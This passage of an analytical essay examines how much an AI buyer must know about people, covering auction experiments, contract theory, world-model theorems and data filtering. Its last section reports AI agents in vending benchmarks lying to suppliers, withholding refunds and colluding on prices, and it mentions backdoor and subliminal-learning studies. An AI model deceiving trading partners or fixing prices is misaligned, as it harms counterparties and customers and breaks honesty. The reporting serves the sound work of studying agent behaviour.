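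Sunder attributes most of the efficiency to the rules of the auction. If goods went to buyers at random, efficiency could fall to nearly zero. Requiring traders to honour their offers and awarding the good to the highest bidder raises the worst-case average for random traders to 75 percent in a simplified model. Letting sellers post offers as well raises it to 81 percent. Efficiency averages only 50 percent if the auction stops after one round of bidding. The rules work because a buyer who values the good highly tends to bid high even when it bids at random, and so tends to buy first.

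#### Where the result depends on the setting

Later work weakened the claim about prices more than the claim about efficiency. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* showed that the average price among random traders can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* denies that prices converge at all. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 among random traders and 1.70 among people. Prices in the original simulations settled towards the end of each period largely because the buyers who could pay most and the sellers who could accept least had already traded and left. Tubaro reports that when Brewer and colleagues kept replacing the units that had been sold, as happens in most real markets, random traders showed no tendency towards equilibrium.

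Gjerstad and Shachat also object to calling the rule against losses a "budget constraint." An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money it doesn't have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to that buyer, because the exchange has no access to that value. The traders therefore had a little rationality built in, and without it efficiency fell as low as 48.8 percent. But this rationality involves no knowledge of people. To follow the rule, the materials-search system would need to know what an hour of computing is worth to its search, which is a fact about its own work.

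A more serious difficulty is that a market can be efficient as a whole while some of its buyers do badly. Clever traders can exploit simple ones. In a 1990 tournament for trading programs, the winner among 30 entries let the others negotiate, then took the deal when bid and ask were close. It could easily have exploited a random bidder.

To do better than random trading, a buyer needs some information about the other traders, but not much. A strategy devised by Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut uses recent bids and asks to estimate how likely an offer at each price is to succeed. A buyer with value *v* then picks the price *p* that maximises (*v* − *p*) × *q*(*p*), where *q*(*p*), the estimated chance that someone accepts, is a simple model of the other traders' behaviour. Programs using improved versions of this strategy and a similar one made about 20 percent more profit than the people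 they traded against, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*.

Knowing a great deal about people, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee good trading. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with three language models from OpenAI and Google, all trained on human writing. Average efficiency ranged from 36 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the round. The models usually improved on the best offer by a single cent and held out for more profit, so rounds often ended with profitable trades left unmade. The comparison with random traders is loose, because the markets differed and each round stopped after 300 turns. Still, it suggests that success in a double auction depends on willingness to close a deal.

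### What the price leaves out

A double auction is close to ideal for an ignorant buyer. The units are identical, delivery is immediate, everyone can see the offers, and the software enforces every deal. The contracts and permits needed for a data centre have few of these features.

#### Contracts that can't cover everything

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using prices has costs, because someone has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. The parties to a service that will run for many years also can't foresee everything they will need, so they sign an agreement that leaves much unspecified.

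Oliver Williamson explained how such gaps become dangerous. One side often has to invest in something that is useful only within that relationship, such as a power line to a particular plant. Once that side has spent the money, the other can use a gap in the contract to demand better terms. For example, a buyer might spend $100 million on a line to get electricity that is worth $150 million to it and costs the plant $20 million to supply. The project as a whole gains $30 million. But once the line is finished, the $100 million is gone whatever the two sides decide, and they have $130 million to divide. If they reopen the terms and split that sum equally, the buyer gets $65 million and loses $35 million overall.

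Oliver Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and later John Moore, explained ownership as a remedy for gaps in contracts. The owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, so if the buyer owns the power plant, no outside owner can use those gaps to demand better terms. The buyer still depends on the fuel seller and the government.

A system could foresee this trap without knowing anything about people. It would only have to assume that the other party will take whatever it can get, and if trained on mathematics, it could derive the rest from game theory. But that assumption is partly wrong about people, who sometimes refuse offers that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount,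 but in experiments people often reject offers below about a fifth of the total. A buyer that expected suppliers to accept any profitable terms would lose some deals without understanding why.

#### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, deals with goods whose quality only the seller knows. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *q* is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer. A buyer might offer 1.4 because the average car is worth 1.5 to a buyer, but only owners whose cars are worth 1.4 or less to them will accept. Those cars have an average quality of 0.7 and are worth an average of 1.05 to the buyer, who therefore loses a quarter of the money on average. Buyers lose money on average at any price, so those who understand the problem make no offers and trade stops, even though every car is worth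 more to a buyer than to its owner.

Used AI chips are a similar case, because the seller knows how heavily they have been used and the buyer doesn't. A system with expertise in physics has an advantage over most buyers because it can test the chips. Engineering can replace knowledge of people wherever an inspection reveals quality, but inspecting a contractor's equipment won't reveal whether the contractor intends to finish the job.

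#### Trust and enforcement

Random traders needed no information about one another's character because the software held everyone to their offers. Outside the laboratory, courts enforce some agreements, but they are slow and expensive. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed business people in Wisconsin for a 1963 study and found that they often settled disputes without suing or even looking at the contract. They kept their promises mainly because they wanted to go on doing business with each other and cared about their reputations.

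A newcomer can use substitutes for trust, such as a deposit held by a third party or payment only on delivery. These work well for a shipment of copper, but for a building that takes two years, somebody has to judge whether the work is good enough to release each payment. The builder has a reason to influence that judgement.

#### Goods with no posted price

When there is no posted price, as with a reserved turbine slot, the buyer has to make an offer or respond to one. A simple case illustrates how much a buyer gains from knowing more about the seller's cost. Suppose a machine is worth $100 million to the buyer, the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and the buyer can make one final offer, which the seller accepts if it covers the cost. A buyer that picks an offer at random between zero and $100 million gains $16.7 million on average. If it knows the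 range of possible costs, its best offer is $50 million, which succeeds half the time and gains $25 million on average. If it knows the seller's exact cost, it can offer that amount and gain $50 million on average.

In this example, a buyer who knows the seller's cost makes three times as much profit as one who knows nothing about the seller, but the uninformed buyer still makes a profit. A system that could afford to overpay and to lose some deals might still acquire quite a lot this way. The example overstates the fully informed buyer's profit, because a real seller who was offered exactly their cost would probably refuse.

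### Why scale changes the answer

In Hayek's example, someone who uses tin can treat its price as a fact about the world, like the temperature, but a large buyer can't, because its own actions affect the price.

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by one percent. Suppose it is constant at 0.5, so the price is proportional to the square of the quantity, and other buyers' purchases stay fixed. A newcomer that adds 1 percent to demand then raises the price by about 2 percent (1.01² is 1.0201), while one that adds 30 percent raises it by 69 percent (1.3² is 1.69). In the second case, if the other buyers used to pay $100 billion, they now pay $169 billion for the same goods. The extra $69 billion is more than the newcomer's own bill of about $51 billion.

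The other buyers are unlikely to keep buying the same amount at that price. If their demand also has an elasticity of 0.5, so that they cut back by half a percent for each one percent increase in price, the price rises by only 35 percent and they end up with 14 percent less. If they instead fear a shortage and order 10 percent more than before, the price rises by 96 percent. The large buyer's costs therefore depend heavily on how other people react. For the newcomer that adds 1 percent, the price rises by 2 percent if the other buyers keep their purchases fixed and by 1 percent if they cut back, a difference it can safely ignore.

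Suppliers and governments react as well. In 1979 the brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, were buying enormous amounts of silver, and the price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of that year to about $50 in January 1980. People sold their cutlery to be melted down. The main New York metals exchange limited how much silver a trader could hold and then, for a time, allowed only trades that closed existing positions. By the end of March the price had fallen below $11, and the Hunts could not meet their debts. They had moved the price as they wanted but had not allowed for the exchange changing its rules.

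A buyer on this scale needs at least a model of how its rivals, suppliers and regulators behave. Without one, it can still place an order, but it can't predict what the order will cost or whether someone will block it.

#### Splitting the order

A large buyer can't reduce its effect on the price by splitting its purchases among many small companies. Thirty companies that each add 1 percent to demand raise the price by the same 69 percent as one company that adds 30 percent. Splitting does make it harder for others to see who is buying and how much more they will buy.

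Secrecy of this kind has worked on a national scale. In the summer of 1972, Soviet buyers negotiated separately with several American grain companies, none of which knew how much the others were selling. They bought roughly a quarter of the US wheat crop, mostly at low prices, before other traders realized what was happening. Wheat prices more than doubled over the following year. Congress then required exporters to report large sales to the government, which made such secret buying harder to repeat. The Soviet buyers took advantage of rival companies' practice of keeping their sales secret from each other. A program without this knowledge could still split its orders, but it would lack information about which sellers talk to each other or what pattern of purchases would make an official suspicious.

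Buying slowly limits the price increase more than splitting the purchases among small companies does. Over several years, producers can build new mines and factories, which raises the elasticity of supply. At an elasticity of 2, a 30 percent increase in demand raises the price by only 14 percent. But producers will build only if they expect the demand to last, and a buyer that hides behind thirty small companies gives them less reason to expect that.

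#### Reactions as one more curve

A system built for physics might treat all these reactions as another curve to fit. It would record how prices, delivery times and refusals change with the size of its orders and choose the order that works out best, without knowing that people were involved. The programs that beat human traders worked in much the same way.

However, they had thousands of bids to learn from, and the rules never changed. A system that has only ever bought 1 percent of supply has no data on what happens at 30 percent, and it may get only one attempt. In 1976 the macroeconomist Robert Lucas identified a deeper problem when he criticised the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect others to do, so a pattern in past data can stop holding as soon as someone begins to exploit it. A curve fitted to the silver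 market of the early 1970s would not have predicted the exchange's new rules, because the exchange had no reason to write them yet. Someone who knew that exchanges protect themselves against large traders could have expected some such response. A system could partly compensate by growing in small steps and watching for signs of trouble, but this would take longer.

Whether such a curve already counts as a human model depends on why one is asking. One broad test is whether the curve would become inaccurate if people behaved differently while the physical world stayed the same. The supply curve for copper would, because it depends on the wages miners will accept and how much investors will risk, as well as on geology. By this test, every buyer large enough to need the curve has a human model, so a designer who wanted to exclude all such models would also have to exclude large purchases.

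A designer who is mainly worried about deception might accept the curve, because it contains nothing about beliefs and so gives the system no direct way to create false ones. How safe this is depends on what the system can vary. If it can change only the size and timing of its orders, it can learn to buy shrewdly. If it can also change the wording of its messages, the name on the order and what it discloses about its plans, then in fitting the curve it will learn which words and omissions get sellers to agree. Some of those would mislead sellers, and the system would favour them because they work, even though it has no concept of a lie.

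## What a capable agent must learn, and whether withheld knowledge returns

A large buyer that fits a curve to sellers' reactions has learned something about people, even if its designers tried to prevent this. Several theorems address whether every capable agent must do the same. They concern world models, meaning information inside an agent from which one can predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. A world model need not capture every aspect of the surroundings, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, so a proof that an agent has one doesn't by itself show that the model covers people.

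### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered regulators such as an airport control tower, which responds to snow and emergencies to keep traffic running. Let S be the events in the system, R the regulator's responses and Z the outcomes. Each event and response together determine one outcome. Regulation succeeds when it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are.

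A regulator is not optimal if it sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes, because it could make outcomes more predictable by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator may still vary its response when the outcome stays the same, but the simplest optimal regulator omits this useless variation. Its response is then a function of the event, R = h(S), and in this sense Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system.

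This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The function h can assign the same response to every event, so a regulator that ignores the system entirely can count as a model of it. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a control tower that crashed every plane would make the outcomes perfectly predictable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the theorem of little use for neural networks, since its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

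Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by considering a regulator that receives information in two stages. The regulator stores what it needs from the first stage in as little memory as possible, and the second determines which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the memory must hold the equivalent of a full probability distribution over the system's states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a broader but weaker result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs and updating them, but those beliefs may be trivial. For example, if a server keeps its power on by paying its electricity bill by standing order, the observer need only describe it as believing that paying works.

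### What a general agent's choices reveal

The best-known modern result, from *General agents contain world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), also depends on a variety of tasks. The setting is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. The transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For example, if a contractor is free (the state) and the agent offers a certain fee (the action), P could be the chance that the contractor accepts (the next state). The probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other.

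The agent receives goals as instructions. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* subgoals to achieve in order. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. This definition of a general agent requires only competence, regardless of how the agent works inside.

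Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, by giving it goals that work as bets. Suppose the contractor accepts the fee with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The agent's goal is to make the offer ten times, returning to the starting state after each, and to end with either at most *r* acceptances or more than *r*. Its first action commits it to one of the two. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 percent chance, so an optimal agent bets on that. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can conclude that the contractor accepts between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. The agent can choose the better bet whatever the true probability is only if its policy carries information about how often the contractor accepts.

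An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, when the two bets are nearly equal, so the observer's estimate is less exact. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a contractor accepts half the time, the observer can recover that rate to within 0.075, as a figure between 0.425 and 0.575, from an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent on goals up to depth 101. The same guarantee holds for an agent with a failure rate of 90 percent on goals up to depth 901, so even a poor agent must carry accurate information to have any success at very long tasks.

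The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same agent could be wrong by almost 0.005, so it could behave as if the event never happens. A court ruling that closes a major mine, like the one in Panama in 2023, may be that rare, so an agent could be competent by this definition and completely unprepared for such a ruling.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error because the agents did well on average. The error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

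Short-sighted agents, which care only about the next step, are an exception. If one fee succeeds with probability 0.7 and another with 0.4, such an agent will choose the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, so its choice shows only which probability is higher. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract even a rough estimate of a transition probability from an optimal agent of this kind.

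#### Hidden states and random choices

Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below 50 percent. For the contractor who accepts half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.079 with goals of depth 201. An agent that chooses partly at random must therefore still learn its environment, though the observer needs deeper goals to get a similar guarantee.

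The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent must know the true probabilities to choose well, and it can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it does not need to know the underlying world. An agent that aims to receive an order confirmation therefore has less to learn than one that aims to have the chips delivered.

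*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, not that it succeeds at every goal. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets, one that wins 75 percent of the time and one that wins 25 percent. If its expected success is within 5 percent of the best possible, it can pick the worse bet at most 7.5 percent of the time. When part of the situation is hidden, the agent also needs a memory that distinguishes between histories that make different outcomes likely. For example, two suppliers may quote the same price while one is still waiting for last month's payment. If the agent's tasks include predicting which will deliver, and their chances of delivering differ greatly, it can't treat them alike and still do well.

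### When the surroundings are people

None of these theorems mentions people, but in large purchases people determine many of the transitions. In Abilene, the step from a request for power to an approved grid connection depended on decisions by staff at a utility and a grid operator. If an agent can steer reliably through such steps for many goals, an observer could work out from its policy how often people agree to what it proposes, which is a behavioural model on the scale of knowledge.

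The same argument implies that an agent whose policy carries no information about how people respond can't be reliably good at long-horizon goals that depend on people's decisions. If designers managed to keep all such information out of a system, it would be bad at negotiating for a data centre, but not necessarily at operating a mine that nobody else wanted, because people would not affect the results of its actions there.

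The result doesn't imply that the agent has a psychological model, because transition probabilities describe what people do, not why. Nayebi shows that competence implies knowledge of the effects of actions but generally not of counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. An agent whose loan application fails at 6 percent interest might know how often lenders accept 7 percent without knowing whether this lender would have accepted it that day. Richens and colleagues add that competence at many goals doesn't require knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. The agent could know that protests and hostile councils go together without knowing whether protests make councils hostile or hostile councils lead to protests, and that ignorance would handicap it in a dispute.

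#### Agents with narrow goals

An agent with a single goal may need very little knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment to an observer who starts with no information about it. For any reward that isn't the same everywhere, the amount in bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. But describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves out most of what there is to know about it. A system whose only goal is cheap electricity must know what to do in each situation it meets, but could know almost nothing else.

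Some agents can achieve several goals but not all. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that an agent which reliably achieves a set of intended results must have a partial model covering the actions that bring them about. Their example is a robot arm that can pick up a block if nothing is on top of the block. The arm needs to predict what happens when it grips such a block, but not what happens across the room.

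Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and prove that an imperfect agent that acts deterministically on the current state can't stay under any fixed failure rate below 100 percent across goals of every depth. Because this makes competence at everything an unrealistic assumption, they check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They observe that success at a long task often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that an agent can be completely wrong about parts of the world it doesn't rely on.

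This means an agent could buy things while knowing little about people, but it would need to know more as its purchases grew. In Abilene, several of the bottlenecks were decisions made by people, including whether to grant tax cuts and bank loans. An agent would have to be right about these decisions even if it were wrong about almost everything else people do.

#### When the learning happens

The theorems describe an agent that is already competent, so they don't show when it became competent. It might have learned how sellers respond from its training data or from its first hundred small purchases, and it might have acquired a fair amount of resources by luck before it learned anything. A designer therefore can't infer from the theorems that a system must study people before it acquires resources.

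Some of the theorems' assumptions also fit large purchases badly. The bets require the agent to return repeatedly to the same starting point, but a buyer that alienates a sole supplier such as ASML can't do that. The probabilities must also stay fixed, but people change their behaviour when a large buyer begins to exploit it. The theorems are therefore better evidence about thousands of routine transactions than about one enormous deal.

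### Can a model recover what its designers left out?

If competence requires knowing how people respond, the value of withholding that knowledge depends on how easily a system can get it back. Experiments so far have dealt with much narrower subjects than people.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can infer a fact that none of its training documents contains. In one experiment, they further trained an OpenAI model on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer other questions about it, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. One distance narrows the location to a circle, and several circles meet at a point. A censor reading the documents one at a time would have found nothing to remove. In other tasks, models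 worked out how biased a coin was from single flips and identified a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. The models were unreliable, though, particularly when a weaker model had to learn a complicated pattern.

Later studies found odder inferences of the same type. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then sometimes behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the models in these two studies, so they would probably miss fewer such hints.

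But the models had already learned about Paris and the nineteenth century from other human writing, so the hints only had to point them to a concept they knew. A system with no concept of a person would have to construct one, which is a different and probably much harder task. The experiment with functions comes closer to that task, since the models had to find a rule from examples, but they already knew the mathematics they needed to express it.

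#### Filters that worked well and less well

Experiments on filtering suggest that withheld knowledge is harder to recover. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, O'Brien and colleagues trained fairly small language models (6.9 billion parameters) on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological weapons. The models did little better than chance on questions about that subject and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, roughly three thousand books' worth. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models that had first learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

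But when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could often use it. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore look up much of what its developers had withheld.

The Chinese company Moonshot got a weaker effect from a similar precaution. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large general-purpose model, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

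One likely reason for the difference is that biology contains many facts that a model can't deduce and has to read, such as how a particular organism responds to a particular treatment. Much of hacking consists of understanding software well enough to see where it will fail, which a model learns from ordinary programming. The difference may also arise because Moonshot's model is much more capable than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot's filter may have missed a good deal, or because a hacking test measures performance at a task, while the biology tests mostly measured factual knowledge.

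If withheld knowledge returns mainly because it can be deduced, a system should be able to recover some knowledge of people. A system trained on mathematics could derive how self-interested sellers behave, though its conclusions would mislead it wherever people care about fairness, as they do in the ultimatum game. It could not learn by reasoning alone the name of the form that a Texas agency requires, or that Oracle's signature on a lease reassures a bank.

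### Traces of people in data that never mentions them

Removing every document about people would still leave evidence of them, because they have rearranged much of the physical world to suit themselves. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah and colleagues used such evidence to help robots learn what people want. In one of their simulated rooms, the shortest path to a door passes through a vase. A robot instructed only to reach the door would break the vase. But a person has been living in the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that the person has been walking around it.

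Such evidence can be strong. If a person who didn't care about the vase would break it on one trip in ten, the chance of it surviving 50 trips with that person would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. If the robot initially thought the person was equally likely to be careful or indifferent, it should be more than 99 percent confident that the person was careful after seeing the vase survive all 50 trips.

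The algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each one, it simulates what a person with those preferences would have done in the recent past, and it favours the preferences that make the present state of the room most likely. It needs the physics of the room, a rough estimate of how long the person has been there, and the assumption that people tend to act on their preferences, which is already a model of humans. So the experiment shows that a robot can learn a lot from how objects are arranged if it already knows to look for signs of a person, but it doesn't show that a robot would think to look for them without that knowledge.

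The training data for a materials-search system would contain similar traces. A database of measured materials probably has many entries for compounds that might make good batteries, and few for those with no known use. A large share of the measurements are at about 25 degrees Celsius and normal atmospheric pressure, conditions that have no special significance in physics. The system's task is also a clue, because searching for a conductor that works at room temperature suggests that its users live at about that temperature. A capable system might infer from enough of these clues that other agents exist, can't tolerate much heat, and want to store electricity. It would need to know much more to predict whether a bank will approve a loan.

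An AI system can leave traces in the data it writes that no reader would detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists began to favour owls too. This happened only when both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model. A system trained from scratch should therefore be unaffected, but developers who used a language model to write physics problems for a supposedly ignorant system couldn't be sure of its ignorance just by reading the problems.

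### From narrow facts to a subject as large as people

Filtering is unlikely to work as well for knowledge of people as it has for biological weapons. If a developer starts with a trillion tokens of text, half of which involve people, and the filter catches 98 percent of that half, 10 billion tokens about people remain. That is more than thirty times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to re-teach their models biology. Knowledge of people is also highly redundant. A fact about a pathogen may appear in a handful of documents, but the fact that buyers pay sellers appears in millions, so removing most of them makes little difference.

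A designer would do better to build the training data from sources other than human writing, such as simulations and instrument readings. Systems trained this way can be very capable. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. However, it did not need to know about people, because the rules of each game fully described its environment.

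A system that buys things gets new evidence with every purchase. Zhu notes that an agent in an unknown environment can use its record of past actions and results to identify how the environment works, and a system might do this without any change to its underlying network. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models no goal that the missing knowledge would have served, and no way to look for it. A buyer has such a goal and can look for the knowledge by trying to trade. Each refusal shows it something sellers will not accept, and a system that pursues resources has a reason to remember that. The results in *Deep Ignorance* therefore probably overstate how long a system that trades would stay ignorant.

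However, the filtered models could read a new passage about biology because they already knew English and a lot of other science. A system from a purely physical background might be unable to tell a supplier's angry email from a receipt. It would have to learn what messages mean from what happened after them. Nobody has measured how long this would take.

An agent can learn from experience only as fast as it gets opportunities to try. It needs nearly 400 independent attempts to estimate, to within 5 percentage points and with 95 percent confidence, how often sellers accept a given offer. An online market for rented computing might provide those in an afternoon. But there may be fewer than 400 multibillion-dollar data-centre loans worldwide in a year, and each takes months to negotiate. Richens and colleagues make the general point that if an agent can't learn the dynamics of its surroundings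 in advance, it has to learn them from experience, and only as fast as those surroundings respond.

Knowledge of people would thus probably return unevenly. A system with a budget and a connection to online sellers would soon learn how sellers respond to its orders, however carefully its designers had chosen the training data. It would learn about lenders, grid operators and councils much more slowly, unless someone let it read about them. Reading would be far quicker because people have already written down most of what the system would otherwise have to learn through repeated refusals.

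## Trials of AI agents in charge of businesses

Since 2025 several companies have given AI agents some money and told them to make a profit, first in simulations and then in real shops. Every agent was a language model and so had extensive knowledge of people, but the simulations differ in how much human behaviour they contain. In the simulation with the least human behaviour, a simple program that had little information beyond its own sales and costs beat four of the five language models.

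### One vending machine for a year

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, released the simulation Vending-Bench 2 in late 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by e-mail, chooses what to stock, sets prices, and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the technology site TechFeed.

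Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the first rankings with about $5,500. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times that record. This is a rough target based on what the machine could earn per day, not actual human results.

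Some of the agents' money came from bluffing. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had been ordering from competitors, but the supplier cut its price by 40 percent, Claude World reports. Such a discount matters a lot when margins are thin. On a drink that costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15, it would raise the profit from 65 cents to $1.25. Opus 4.6 also saved hundreds of dollars over the year by not paying refunds.

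The published scores don't separate what a model earned by bargaining from what it earned by stocking the right drinks, and comparisons between models give conflicting evidence about whether deception is profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that deceived less than its predecessors and also made less money. The next model, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), went back to lying, for example by inventing a cheaper competing distributor, but still did worse than the older Opus 4.7. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so a better test would run the same model with and without the ability to write its own messages to suppliers.

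The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are also language models, which makes bluffing easier. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an eloquent agent can talk such a supplier into selling below its set minimum price. A real wholesaler might check its order book before rewarding a customer who claims to be loyal. Vending-Bench 2 therefore partly measures skill at persuading another language model, and it's unclear how much of that skill would work on people.

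#### Rivals who can write to each other

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines in the same place and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. They know that their rivals are AI systems but not which model is which, because each has a human pseudonym. In a round in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* treats Opus 5's record of $11,182 as the result of a competition like this one, but TechFeed lists it as a solo score, which would mean that none of it came from deals with rivals.

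All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to an account relayed by Reece (2026). If 300 customers divided equally among the three machines, each machine would make a $65 profit at the agreed price. If the one-cent difference drew all 300 to Sol, it would make $192. A program that knew only its rivals' prices could have learned to undercut them by trial and error, but it could not have arranged the agreement first, because that required working out what would persuade the others.

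Collusion didn't guarantee success. In five Arena runs, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. GPT-5.5 never accepted such a proposal and still finished ahead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also beat Fable 5, though Fable 5 sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents.

In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it under the name of market stabilisation. It also reasoned that simulated customers could not really be hurt, so it might behave better with real ones. Its conduct still weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from language models' understanding of moral norms, since Fable 5 evidently understood the norm and broke it.

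### Replacing people with formulas

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all of the conversation from running a business. In its simulation, an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan (somewhat under $6,000). The agent buys from a fixed catalogue of 1,372 products at fixed costs and has nobody to bargain with. Every order reaches the warehouse three days later. The agent pays 35 yuan each time staff visit a machine to restock it, and the staff always do what it asks.

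The simulator models customers with a formula. Each product in a machine has an "attraction", which depends on its popularity, the weather, how full the machine is and the price. The price enters the formula as (*p*/*r*)^(−ε), where *p* is the agent's price, *r* is a reference price and ε is between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site. When ε is 3, a price 10 percent above the reference reduces a product's attraction by about a quarter. The simulator draws a random number of customers, which is higher on average when the products' total attraction is higher. Each customer picks a product with a probability equal to that product's share of the total attraction.

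Shi and colleagues fitted most of the formula to six months of sales from 99 real machines. Over an eight-week test period, it reproduced total sales to within 0.7 percent, though its errors in predicting each machine's weekly sales added up to 47 percent of sales. They chose the profit margins and price sensitivities themselves, so the amounts agents earn don't predict what a real business would make.

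Shi and colleagues compared five language models with a conventional stock-control program. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales and sets stock levels by balancing the profit lost when a product runs out against the cost of overstocking. For example, if a snack earns 4 yuan when sold and loses 1 yuan when it spoils, the best stock level covers demand 80 percent of the time (4/(4 + 1)). The program also tests small price changes and keeps those that raise profit. On the scale of knowledge about people, it reaches only the level of a behavioural model.

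| Agent | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Quality of product range | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.99 | 89% |
| Stock-control program | 211 | 1.03 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.82 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 0.62 | 82% |
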